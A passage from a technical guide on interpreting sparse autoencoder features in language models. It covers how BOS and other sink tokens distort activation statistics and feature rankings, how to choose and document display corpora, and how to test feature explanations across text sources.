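where the sums run over tokens. They computed $w_1$ in the middle layer of several models on up to 128 passages from Wikipedia articles, then dropped some tokens and found the main direction again. The table gives the results for passages of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | BOS added | All tokens | Without position zero | Also without special tokens |
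|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In Llama with a BOS token, nearly all of the extreme variance is on that token, so dropping it from the statistics leaves ordinary vectors. Without BOS, some of the massive activations move to later tokens, and dropping the first position reduces the share only from 98% to 91%. Delisle and Tan don't identify these later tokens, which could be full stops or newlines; *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes both as possible carriers. A researcher who leaves BOS out of the input and discards the first token could therefore still have lists full of extreme vectors,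 on tokens that look like legitimate examples.

The word that replaces BOS in first position also becomes a poor example. If a passage begins with "Paris", the vector for "Paris" may mostly reflect its position, and features for cities may not fire on it. In one informal experiment, tokens had vectors much more similar to their vectors in ordinary text when they followed BOS than when they appeared alone. Putting an unrelated word in front also helped, so much of the benefit comes from not being first.

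Gemma's share, by contrast, falls to 8.8% without BOS, so the BOS token itself, and not just the first position, seems to cause the massive activations. This drop doesn't justify leaving the token out, because a small $w_1$ shows only that no single direction dominates, not that the words have their normal vectors. In the informal experiment, Gemma's single-token vectors were closest to normal when BOS came first. Lieberum and colleagues also trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on vectors from sequences with a BOS token, so removing it creates another mismatch between training and display.

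Discarding the BOS vector from the statistics loses little information about the text, but removing its effect from the model can make predictions much worse. Delisle and Tan replaced each vector's component along the main direction with the average over all tokens. In Llama, this raised the next-token prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for the token's position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60. Llama's predictions depend on the extreme value at the first position, but that value conveys nothing about the passage. In Qwen2.5 7B, using the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so position alone doesn't determine the value there.

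A rule about the first position doesn't work for every model. Qwen2.5's share stays above 99% with or without that position, because other tokens also have massive activations. Pythia has a similar problem. In Delisle and Tan's tests, extreme vectors made up 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. The passages averaged about 75 tokens, so there was roughly one extreme vector per passage in GPT-2 and two in Pythia.

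The layer also matters. In Pythia-160M, the main direction accounted for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. In copies of the model with random weights, it never accounted for much more than 5%. A dashboard for an early layer may therefore need no correction even if one for a middle layer does.

### Position zero may be padding

In the Gemma row with BOS, dropping position zero reduces the share only from 76.5% to 66.7%, but dropping special tokens reduces it to 14.9%. If BOS always came first, the two exclusions would have nearly the same effect.

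The likely explanation is left padding. If padding is added before short passages, position zero contains a BOS token only in full-length passages. Delisle and Tan don't state which side they padded in this test, but their token counts fit this explanation. Adding BOS to 128 passages increased the total by only 78 tokens, from 10,033 to 10,111. The other 50 passages must already have been at the 128-token limit, so BOS replaced an existing token.

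With left padding, dropping position zero would therefore remove 50 of the 128 BOS tokens and leave 78. The variance along the main direction was originally $76.5/23.5 = 3.26$ times the rest. If that variance is proportional to the number of BOS tokens, the new ratio is

$$3.26 \times \frac{78}{128} = 1.99$$

which gives a share of $1.99/2.99$, or 66.5%. The measured value was 66.7%.

The results for a limit of 512 tokens also fit. Adding BOS increased the count by exactly 128, so no passage reached the limit and every one had padding on the left. Dropping position zero should then remove no BOS tokens, and the share stayed at 70.8%. When Delisle and Tan dropped the special tokens instead, the share fell to 11.8%.

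Code that deletes the first column of the activation table can miss most BOS tokens without producing an error, because padding may come before them. Researchers should identify special tokens by their token IDs and count positions from the first token that isn't padding.

### SAEs trained without the extreme vectors

The Qwen team removed activation vectors with extreme norms when training its SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* reports that these vectors occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token, but it gives no cutoff, so readers can't reproduce the filter exactly. If the displayed examples include every token, the SAEs will run on some vectors unlike those they were trained on.

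Delisle and Tan measured the effect on SAEs for Qwen3-8B. They tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median vector length. The table shows results for the SAEs with 50 active features per token and a cutoff of 10.

| Layer | Vectors removed | FVU on all tokens | FVU after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.80% | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.82% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.82% | 0.07 | 0.28 |

In 128-token sequences, 0.8% of vectors is about one per sequence. At layer 7, including that vector makes the SAE score worse than a constant guess, though the SAE explains three-quarters of the variance in the rest. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same vectors at that layer, so those vectors must be far longer than the others. At layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 both removed 0.82% of vectors but a cutoff of 20 removed none, so a single multiple of the median may not work for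 every layer.

At layers 18 and 30, the FVU is lower on all tokens than after the extreme tokens are removed. But the variance along the dominant direction hides errors in other directions, as it did for short sequences in Pythia-160M. At layer 18, the squared error outside the dominant direction was about 21 times the variance outside it when Delisle and Tan included every token, and 0.34 times when they removed the extreme ones.

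They also trained their own SAEs with and without extreme vectors, which makes the cause clearer. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on filtered data had an FVU of 6.44 on all tokens, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary SAE. On tokens below the cutoff, the two were almost equal, at 0.172 and 0.174. GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B showed the same pattern, but for Qwen2.5 7B the filtered SAE was somewhat worse even on ordinary tokens. Filtering during training therefore usually does little harm to reconstruction on ordinary tokens, provided that users skip the extreme vectors later too. Researchers who insert the SAE into the model should leave the original vectors in place on the skipped tokens, and those who build dashboards should exclude these tokens from the lists of examples.

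Removing special tokens doesn't always remove the dominant direction. Gemma Scope 2 excludes start, end and padding tokens, and Delisle and Tan did the same when they tested its SAEs for Gemma 3 1B. At the two earlier layers they tested, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the dominant direction was still about 2.1 times the total FVU. The SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction must still contain about half of the variance.

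### The features that look most important

Researchers can't read tens of thousands of dashboards, so they often start with the features that most affect the model's predictions. A common way to rank features is to set each one to zero in turn and measure how much the prediction loss rises. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations can badly distort this ranking.

They trained several SAEs on the same data with different random starting points, and counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many of the top features mainly reconstructed the dominant direction, and each SAE used a different set of features to do this.

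Two features are enough to show why. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. An SAE could learn

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$$

and reconstruct a massive activation of size $a$ perfectly as

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

because the parts along $u$ cancel. Any choice of $u$ works, so there is no reason for two SAEs to choose the same one. If a researcher removes one of the features, the cancellation fails and the squared error is $a^2 / (4\cos^2\theta)$. With $\theta = 80°$ this is $8.3\,a^2$, whereas removing both features leaves an error of only $a^2$. Each feature looks very important by itself, even though neither tells us anything about the text.

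Delisle and Tan's main proposed correction is to subtract the component along the dominant direction before training the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the proportion of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, leaving the first position out when ranking the features raised the proportion from 5.5% to 70% without retraining the SAEs. Leaving that position out of training but not out of the ranking gave only 40%, which is further evidence that the training and display choices should match.

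The corrected features were usually easier to explain. Delisle and Tan ran a detection test on the 100 most important features, with one language model writing the descriptions and another making the predictions. The table gives the probability that a passage where the feature fired got a higher score than a random one where it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Each cell shows this probability before and after the correction.

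| Model | Qwen2.5 32B explains | Mistral Small explains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 → 0.74 | 0.63 → 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.76 |

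Before the correction, explanations of the most important features in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen were often little better than guesses. Scores for 100 randomly chosen features changed by only about 0.03 at most, so the problem was largely confined to the highest-ranked features. The gains were smaller in a harder test, where the passages that didn't activate a feature did activate a similar one. In that test, when Mistral wrote the explanations, scores for GPT-2 and Qwen were slightly lower after the correction.

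Scores also fell for Llama and for Gemma 2 2B, though Gemma's drop was close to the statistical noise. Llama's scores may have fallen because its uncorrected features were easy to describe. Many of them fire almost only on BOS, and each test passage consisted of a target token and up to 32 tokens before it. Since nothing comes before BOS, a passage targeting it would contain only that token, and the label "start of text" would identify it every time. If so, the higher uncorrected score came from labels that were accurate but useless. Delisle and Tan didn't test this explanation.

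### Chat templates and document separators

Some chat template tokens cause the same problem as BOS. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they skipped the template tokens that open the user's turn. Those tokens had much longer vectors than the rest and were the same in every document.

A template token can be dropped if it and everything before it are the same in every conversation. Its vector is then the same too, so it contains no information about a particular conversation. This applies to the opening of the first turn and to any fixed system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message).

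Unlike the beginning-of-sequence token, template tokens that follow the user's message can carry information about that message in their vectors, as shown by the chat features that Minder and colleagues found. Researchers studying a chat model should keep these later template tokens, preferably in a separate list so that they don't displace examples on ordinary words.

The end-of-sequence token that separates packed documents has text before it, so its vector can vary, but it may also act as a sink. A highlighted separator is a poor example for most features, so it makes sense to leave separators out of the main list. This won't remove every extreme vector, though. In the base version of Mistral-7B, 63% of the outliers were BOS tokens, 26% were the first newline and 11% were paragraph symbols. In a small Qwen chat model, 71% were other tokens within the first ten positions.

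### A check that readers can run

The effect of these tokens is easy to test on any model and SAE that can be downloaded. The researcher should run the model once, with BOS in the input if the model expects it, and save each token's feature activations, vector length and position. From these saved results, the researcher then makes three versions of the top examples and density:

1. All tokens except padding.
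2. The same tokens without BOS, separators and the fixed opening of a chat template.
3. The second version without the first ten real positions.

Beginning-of-sequence tokens should be removed from the results rather than the input, because deleting them from the input would change the vectors of the remaining tokens.

| What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The examples and density barely change | Special tokens and early positions have little effect on this feature |
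| The second list is different, and density falls by up to $1/L$ | The feature fires on BOS as well as on text |
| The second list is empty | The feature fires only on special tokens in this corpus |
| The list changes only in the third version | Another sink lies near the start, or the feature tracks position |
| All three lists are full of punctuation or newlines | Massive activations may occur later in the text, or the feature may simply detect punctuation |

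The researcher can use the saved vector lengths to distinguish between the two explanations in the last row. If the marked tokens have vectors many times longer than the median, the researcher should make another list without those tokens. If the vectors are of normal length, the feature probably responds to punctuation.

The third version is best kept as a diagnostic, because a feature for greetings, headlines or opening sentences might have all its best examples in the first ten positions.

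## How should a corpus be chosen, and its examples checked?

The best display corpus depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Text like the SAE's training corpus suits claims about the SAE itself, while text like the model's everyday input suits claims about how the model behaves in use. A general claim about what a feature means needs both. The researcher should also test any explanation on text from a source that wasn't used to write it.

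### Matching the text to the claim

Text similar to an SAE's training corpus is the best choice for estimating how many of the SAE's features are interpretable or dead, because it contains the most examples of those features. In Paulo and colleagues' 10-million-token samples, an average of 30% of the Gemma SAEs' features fired no more than 200 times on RedPajama-v2, compared with 15% on the Pile, which is closer to their training text.

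The researcher should also use the same context length as in training. Lengthening the RedPajama-v2 sequences from 256 tokens to the training length of 1,024 cut the share of features that never fired from 15% to 5%, so much of the apparent mismatch between corpora was due to sequence length.

Text that resembles the training data may rarely include the situations that matter when people use the model. A refusal feature, for instance, might have only a few examples, from web pages that quote a chatbot.

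For claims about behaviour in use, the researcher should run the chat model on real prompts and its own replies, including the template tokens. The densities then measure how often features fire for actual users. This choice reduces coverage, so a feature for medieval coins may look dead if nobody in the sample asked about them. The results also depend on which users are sampled, since people trying out a public chatbot may want different things from a company's customers.

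In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, using equal numbers of passages from the chat dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M and the web corpus FineWeb. They put Llama's standard chat opening before every web passage, so the model processed it as a user's message. This keeps the format constant, but the web examples show how the model processes text pasted into a chat, which may differ from how it processes an ordinary document.

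Using two sources doubles the reading, and the two lists of examples may lead to different labels, as they did for the sarcasm features that Wang and colleagues studied. The label should then cover both uses or name the source it applies to.

### Collecting the examples

The following procedure keeps the sources apart:

1. Choose the sources, for example web pages, chats, code and text in other languages.
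2. Split each source's documents at random into two halves, one for writing explanations and one for testing them.
3. Run the same number of tokens from each source through the model, with the same context length and the same rule for special tokens.
4. From each half of each source, keep 40 passages per feature: the 20 with the highest activations, ten from the middle third of the feature's firings and ten from the lowest third. Take at most one passage from any document.
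5. Label every passage with its source, document, position and activation.
6. Record each feature's density in each source, along with the number of tokens and documents.
7. Keep a pool of passages from each source on which the feature doesn't fire.

The fixed number of examples per source stops code, or any other source with strong activations, from filling the list. Separate densities for each source are more useful than a single figure because anyone can combine them for a different mixture. Neuronpedia's *fall update* describes dashboards that already partly separate sources, with one set of top examples from chats and another from other text, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and for Llama and Qwen models.

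The thirds in step 4 are thirds of the firings, ranked by activation. Equal slices of the activation range would give a very different sample. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times and its activations follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$. The highest activation will be around $m \ln 1000$, or $6.9m$. Cutting the range from 0 to $6.9m$ into ten equal slices would put about half of the firings in the lowest slice and only one or two in the highest. Ranking the firings and cutting them into tenths would put 100 in each, but the top tenth would start at $2.3m$, a third of the way up the range. A sample from that tenth would probably miss the strongest activations, so the procedure collects those separately.

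It is worth writing one explanation from a feature's top examples and another from the whole range, because neither method is always better. For one feature from Paulo and colleagues, the top examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, with a detection score of 0.74. Examples from the whole range showed that the feature also fired on "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader explanation scored 0.93. For a second feature, the top examples clearly involved food, often leftovers, and the explanation scored 0.89. The whole-range examples led to a vague explanation about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The researcher should therefore test both explanations on passages from the whole range.

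### Tokens and storage for 16,384 features

About 10% of the features in a 16,384-feature Gemma SAE fired fewer than 200 times in Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens. If firings come in bursts of five, a feature with 200 firings yields about 40 separate passages. The procedure needs 80 passages per source, 40 from each half, so the researcher should run about 20 million tokens from each source, or 80 million for four sources. That should be enough for roughly nine in ten features on broad web text. A feature for Python syntax will still have too few examples in chats about cooking, and the dashboard should show that shortage instead of adding examples from another source.

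The storage needed depends mainly on whether the researcher saves zero activations. The estimates below assume 50 active features per token, about as many as in the Gemma SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used.

| What to store | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation, including zeros | 80 million tokens × 16,384 features × 2 bytes | 2.6 TB |
| Nonzero activations only | 80 million tokens × 50 features × 4 bytes | 16 GB |
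| Example passages | 16,384 features × 4 sources × 80 passages × 128 tokens × 6 bytes | 4 GB |
| The text, as token IDs | 80 million tokens × 4 bytes | 0.3 GB |

The last three rows add up to about 20 GB, which fits on a laptop. The estimate for the passages seems reasonable, if a little low, compared with a real collection. Transluce, Choi and colleagues' research organisation, published 427 GB of examples for all 458,752 neurons they studied. At the same size per neuron, 16,384 features would need 15 GB. Generating the full collection took about 64 hours on two A100 graphics processors.

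A single SAE needs less computation. Running a model with 9 billion parameters on 80 million tokens requires about $2 \times 9 \times 10^9 \times 80 \times 10^6 = 1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which takes a few hours on one A100. Applying the SAE's encoder adds less than 1% to that.

### Why a good score may not carry over

EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, suggested treating an explanation as a classifier that predicts whether a feature fires in a passage. Recall is the share of passages activating the feature that the explanation identifies, and precision is the share of identified passages that activate the feature. Both depend on the corpus, even when the explanation and the feature stay the same.

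Take recall first. A feature may fire on several kinds of text, and the corpus determines how much each kind counts. Let $q_g(D)$ be the share of the feature's firing passages in corpus $D$ that belong to kind $g$, and let $R_g$ be the share of that kind that the explanation identifies. If half of the test passages are firing ones, the detection accuracy is

$$A(D) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_g q_g(D)\,R_g + S(D)\right]$$

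where $S(D)$ is the share of non-firing passages that the explanation correctly rejects.

Suppose a feature responds to measured quantities in instructions. On the web, 95% of its firing passages are recipes and 5% are laboratory protocols, while in scientific papers the shares are reversed. An explaining model that has seen mostly recipes writes "kitchen measures". That explanation fits every recipe and no protocol, and it rejects 98% of the non-firing passages. Its accuracy is $(0.95 + 0.98)/2$, or about 97%, on the web and $(0.05 + 0.98)/2$, or about 52%, on scientific papers. Testing it on new web passages wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would also be mostly recipes.

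An explanation's precision depends on how rare the feature is. Suppose an explanation matches 95% of the passages where a feature fires and wrongly matches 1% of the others, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 97%. If the feature fires in one web passage in 1,000, then it fires in 100 of 100,000 passages. The explanation matches 95 of these and 999 others, so its precision is only 9%. In a set of chats where the feature fires in one passage in ten, the same error rates give a precision of 91%.

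Randomly chosen non-firing passages can also make the test too easy. If "stop" appears in one passage in 500, a sample of 100 non-firing passages has an 82% chance of not containing it. An explanation of the "don't stop" feature that covers every "stop" would then score no worse for being too broad. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding harder cases among the passages that activate similar features.

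In their own comparison of corpora, the median detection score was 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile, compared with 0.51 for random explanations. They seem to have used the same corpus to write and score each explanation, so the result shows that features are about equally easy to explain on either corpus, but not that an explanation written from one works on the other. Both corpora are also broad mixtures with a lot of web text, so switching between them is a smaller change than switching from web pages to chats.

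### Testing an explanation on another source

Choi and colleagues used separate sets of text for writing and scoring descriptions, so a description could not score well just by fitting the passages it was written from. But every set had the same half-and-half mixture of chats and web pages, so a description that missed how a neuron behaves in code could still score well on all of them.

A cross-source test needs explanations from at least two sources. Let $A(s,t)$ be the accuracy of an explanation written from source $s$ and tested on held-out passages from source $t$. The loss from moving the explanation is

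$$L(s,t) = A(t,t) - A(s,t)$$

Here are invented results for one feature:

| Source of the explanation | Accuracy on web pages | Accuracy on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chats | 0.72 | 0.88 |

On chats, the web explanation scores 0.28 lower than the chat explanation, so it misses something that the chat examples made clear. If the chat explanation had scored only 0.62, the difference would have been 0.02, and the web explanation's low score would mostly reflect how hard the feature is to describe in chats.

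The firing and non-firing passages in each test should come from the same source, or the scoring model could succeed just by distinguishing chats from web pages. Nobody should revise the explanation after seeing the test passages. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which studies features that apply to whole 128-token passages, keeps each explanation fixed while a model scores it on eight passages. In a separate check of whether a feature represents a reusable concept, the judge receives ten passages from different held-out documents, without information about how strongly each one activates the feature.

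The test must include passages from the new source that make the feature fire. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which studies SAEs for images, warns that a low false-alarm rate on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee reliable detection of the concept. For example, an explanation that a feature fires on recipes will correctly predict that it doesn't fire on thousands of chats about tax, but this isn't evidence that the explanation describes what the feature does in chats.

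One extra source may not be enough, because it can have its own quirks. When Heindrich and colleagues tested features for answerability on BoolQ, all the unanswerable cases came from pairing a question with the passage for a similar question. A feature that detects such mismatches would do well on this test without detecting unanswerable questions in general.

The test is affordable. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, detection on 100 passages with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 per 100,000 features. Testing explanations from each of four sources on passages from all four takes 16 scores per feature, which costs about $1,540 for all 16,384 features or $47 for a sample of 500. With 100 passages per score and accuracies near 0.75, chance can easily produce a gap of 0.1 between two scores for a single feature. The average over 500 features is much more reliable.

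### Checking the examples without an explanation

A low score can result from a poor explanation of a clear feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem with a test called intruder detection. A reader sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to pick out the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength. The test marks the firing tokens in those four and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

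Paulo and Belrose did the readers' task themselves for 56 features from SAEs for the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the highest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can do most of this work.

In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder activated it at a different strength. When four passages came from the top tenth of activations and the intruder came from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. Weak activations therefore often look different from strong ones, so there is good reason to collect both.

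The test could be adapted to compare sources. A reader would see four web passages that activate the feature, then choose which of two chat passages also activates it. Because both candidates are chats, recognising the source wouldn't help. If readers easily spot intruders among web passages but do no better than chance here, the web examples don't show what the feature responds to in chats. In 50 trials, a reader who guessed would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time.

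Human readers can also catch features that automatic scores wrongly approve. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a tool for finding out why a feature's explanation is bad. They applied it to 16,384 features of a Gemma 2 9B SAE, with 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of the activation distribution. Three language models explained each feature, and each explanation received three scores. Three experts each sorted about 100 features by hand into categories such as "well-explained" and "noisy activation" (the examples share no coherent pattern). A classifier trained on their choices sorted the rest.

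The comparison used 233 features for which one of the researchers had set reference labels with help from a language model. A rule based on automatic measures alone found 10% of the noisy features and labeled 58% of them well-explained. The experts and their classifiers found 67% to 87% of the noisy features. Across all categories, however, they did only slightly better than the rule, largely because the classifiers did poorly on features the experts hadn't inspected.

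Kim and colleagues blame noisy features on the SAE, but all their examples came from Neuronpedia's dashboards. A feature can look noisy because the display corpus lacks its clearest examples, or because the sequences are too short. Before blaming the SAE, a researcher should look at examples from another source. One of the experts asked for a way to enter custom text and see whether a feature fires, which would also help with this.

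The order of reading also matters. One expert read the explanations before the examples and later reversed three decisions as a result. The two experts who usually looked at the examples first did not have this problem.

### Probing with short templates

An agent uses the short templates in *From Input to Output* to interpret features, and it can do so without scanning a corpus. It first tries 255,994 tokens from Gemma 2's vocabulary, each after a BOS token. It then proposes an explanation, has a language model write test sentences, and revises the explanation in up to ten rounds.

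The input score combines two measures. Coverage, $C$, is the share of sentences written to fit the explanation that activate the feature. Boundary rejection, $B$, is the share of sentences written to fall just outside the explanation that don't activate it. The score is their harmonic mean,

$$S_{in} = \frac{2CB}{C + B}$$

The agent interpreted the same 100 Gemma Scope features twice, starting once from Neuronpedia's examples and once from the templates.

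| Starting evidence | First score | Final score | Final coverage | Final boundary rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia examples | 82.1% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Short templates | 72.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% | 92.6% |

Explanations based on corpus examples were better at first than those based on templates, but revision removed most of the difference. The remaining difference was in coverage, as sentences that fit the template-based explanations were less likely to activate the feature.

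For a single feature, the templates require 0.59 million token positions on average, including follow-up scans, while the corpus scan behind the Neuronpedia dashboard reads 4.72 million. But one corpus scan serves every feature, whereas the agent ran follow-up scans separately for each feature that needed them. For all 100 features, the agent read 8.79 million positions, 86% more than the corpus scan. At the average rate of follow-up scanning, the corpus scan reads fewer positions once there are about 51 features. The amount of follow-up scanning varied a lot between features, since only five needed any.

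Templates can find tokens that are missing from a feature's corpus examples. For the multilingual "in the" feature, Neuronpedia's 45 examples mostly marked the English word "the", and none contained any of the 22 tokens that the template scan found. Those tokens included the run-together "InThe", with an activation of 40.25, and the Italian "Nella", with 17.75. For the programming feature, a separate scan with six templates ranked "endforeach" first in five and second in the other, with activations from 23.4 to 32.5. These tokens may well occur in Neuronpedia's corpus, since the examples show only part of it.

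The first case also shows a weakness in the input score. An explanation that mentioned only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella" scored 100% for both coverage and boundary rejection, although the feature also fires on words in other languages. The score only measures whether text that fits the explanation activates the feature. Measuring how much of the feature's activity the explanation leaves out requires a sample of real firings from a corpus.

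Short templates also miss features that need context. One feature fired on none of the 255,994 tokens when each followed only a BOS token. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". Here the agent had to find only one extra word. A feature that depends on a heading 300 tokens earlier, or on a request that the assistant has already refused twice, would be much harder to find this way.

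The two methods work best together. After finding "endforeach" with a template, a researcher can search a code corpus for the word and check whether the feature fires in real programs. If several explanations fit the results, targeted prompts can help decide between them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automate this step with an agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them on prompts designed to distinguish between them. On Gemma 2 models, the agent's explanations were better than labels written in one attempt.

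### What a dashboard should state

Readers need to know where activation examples came from to judge them properly. One of Neuronpedia's pages for Llama Scope gives the display dataset and the number and length of the passages. The rest of the configuration is listed as "No Configuration Found", so a reader can't tell from the page whether the passages were packed or how BOS was handled. Wang and colleagues mention only in a footnote that their display text differs from their SAE's training text.

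A complete description would fit in a short table like this one, with invented entries:

| Fact | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus and version | Names of all four datasets, with release numbers and download dates | Datasets change, and filtered versions can lack whole kinds of text |
| Mixture | 25% each of web pages, chats, code and non-English text, by tokens | It affects the overall density and any combined list of examples |
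| Number of tokens | 20 million per source, with the number of documents | It limits what an absence of firings can show |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens read, 128 shown | The cause of an activation may lie outside the passage on the page |
| Packing | One document per sequence, padding excluded | Text from another document can activate a feature |
| Special-token rule | BOS in the input, but not in examples or densities | BOS can fill the top of a list or add to a density |
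| SAE training corpus | Dataset name and version, context length and special-token rule | Readers can see how far the display text differs from it |

The page should also name the exact model that produced the activations, since a base model and its chat version can activate different features on the same text. If the SAE's training corpus is proprietary, the entry should include that fact and whatever the developer has disclosed about the mixture.
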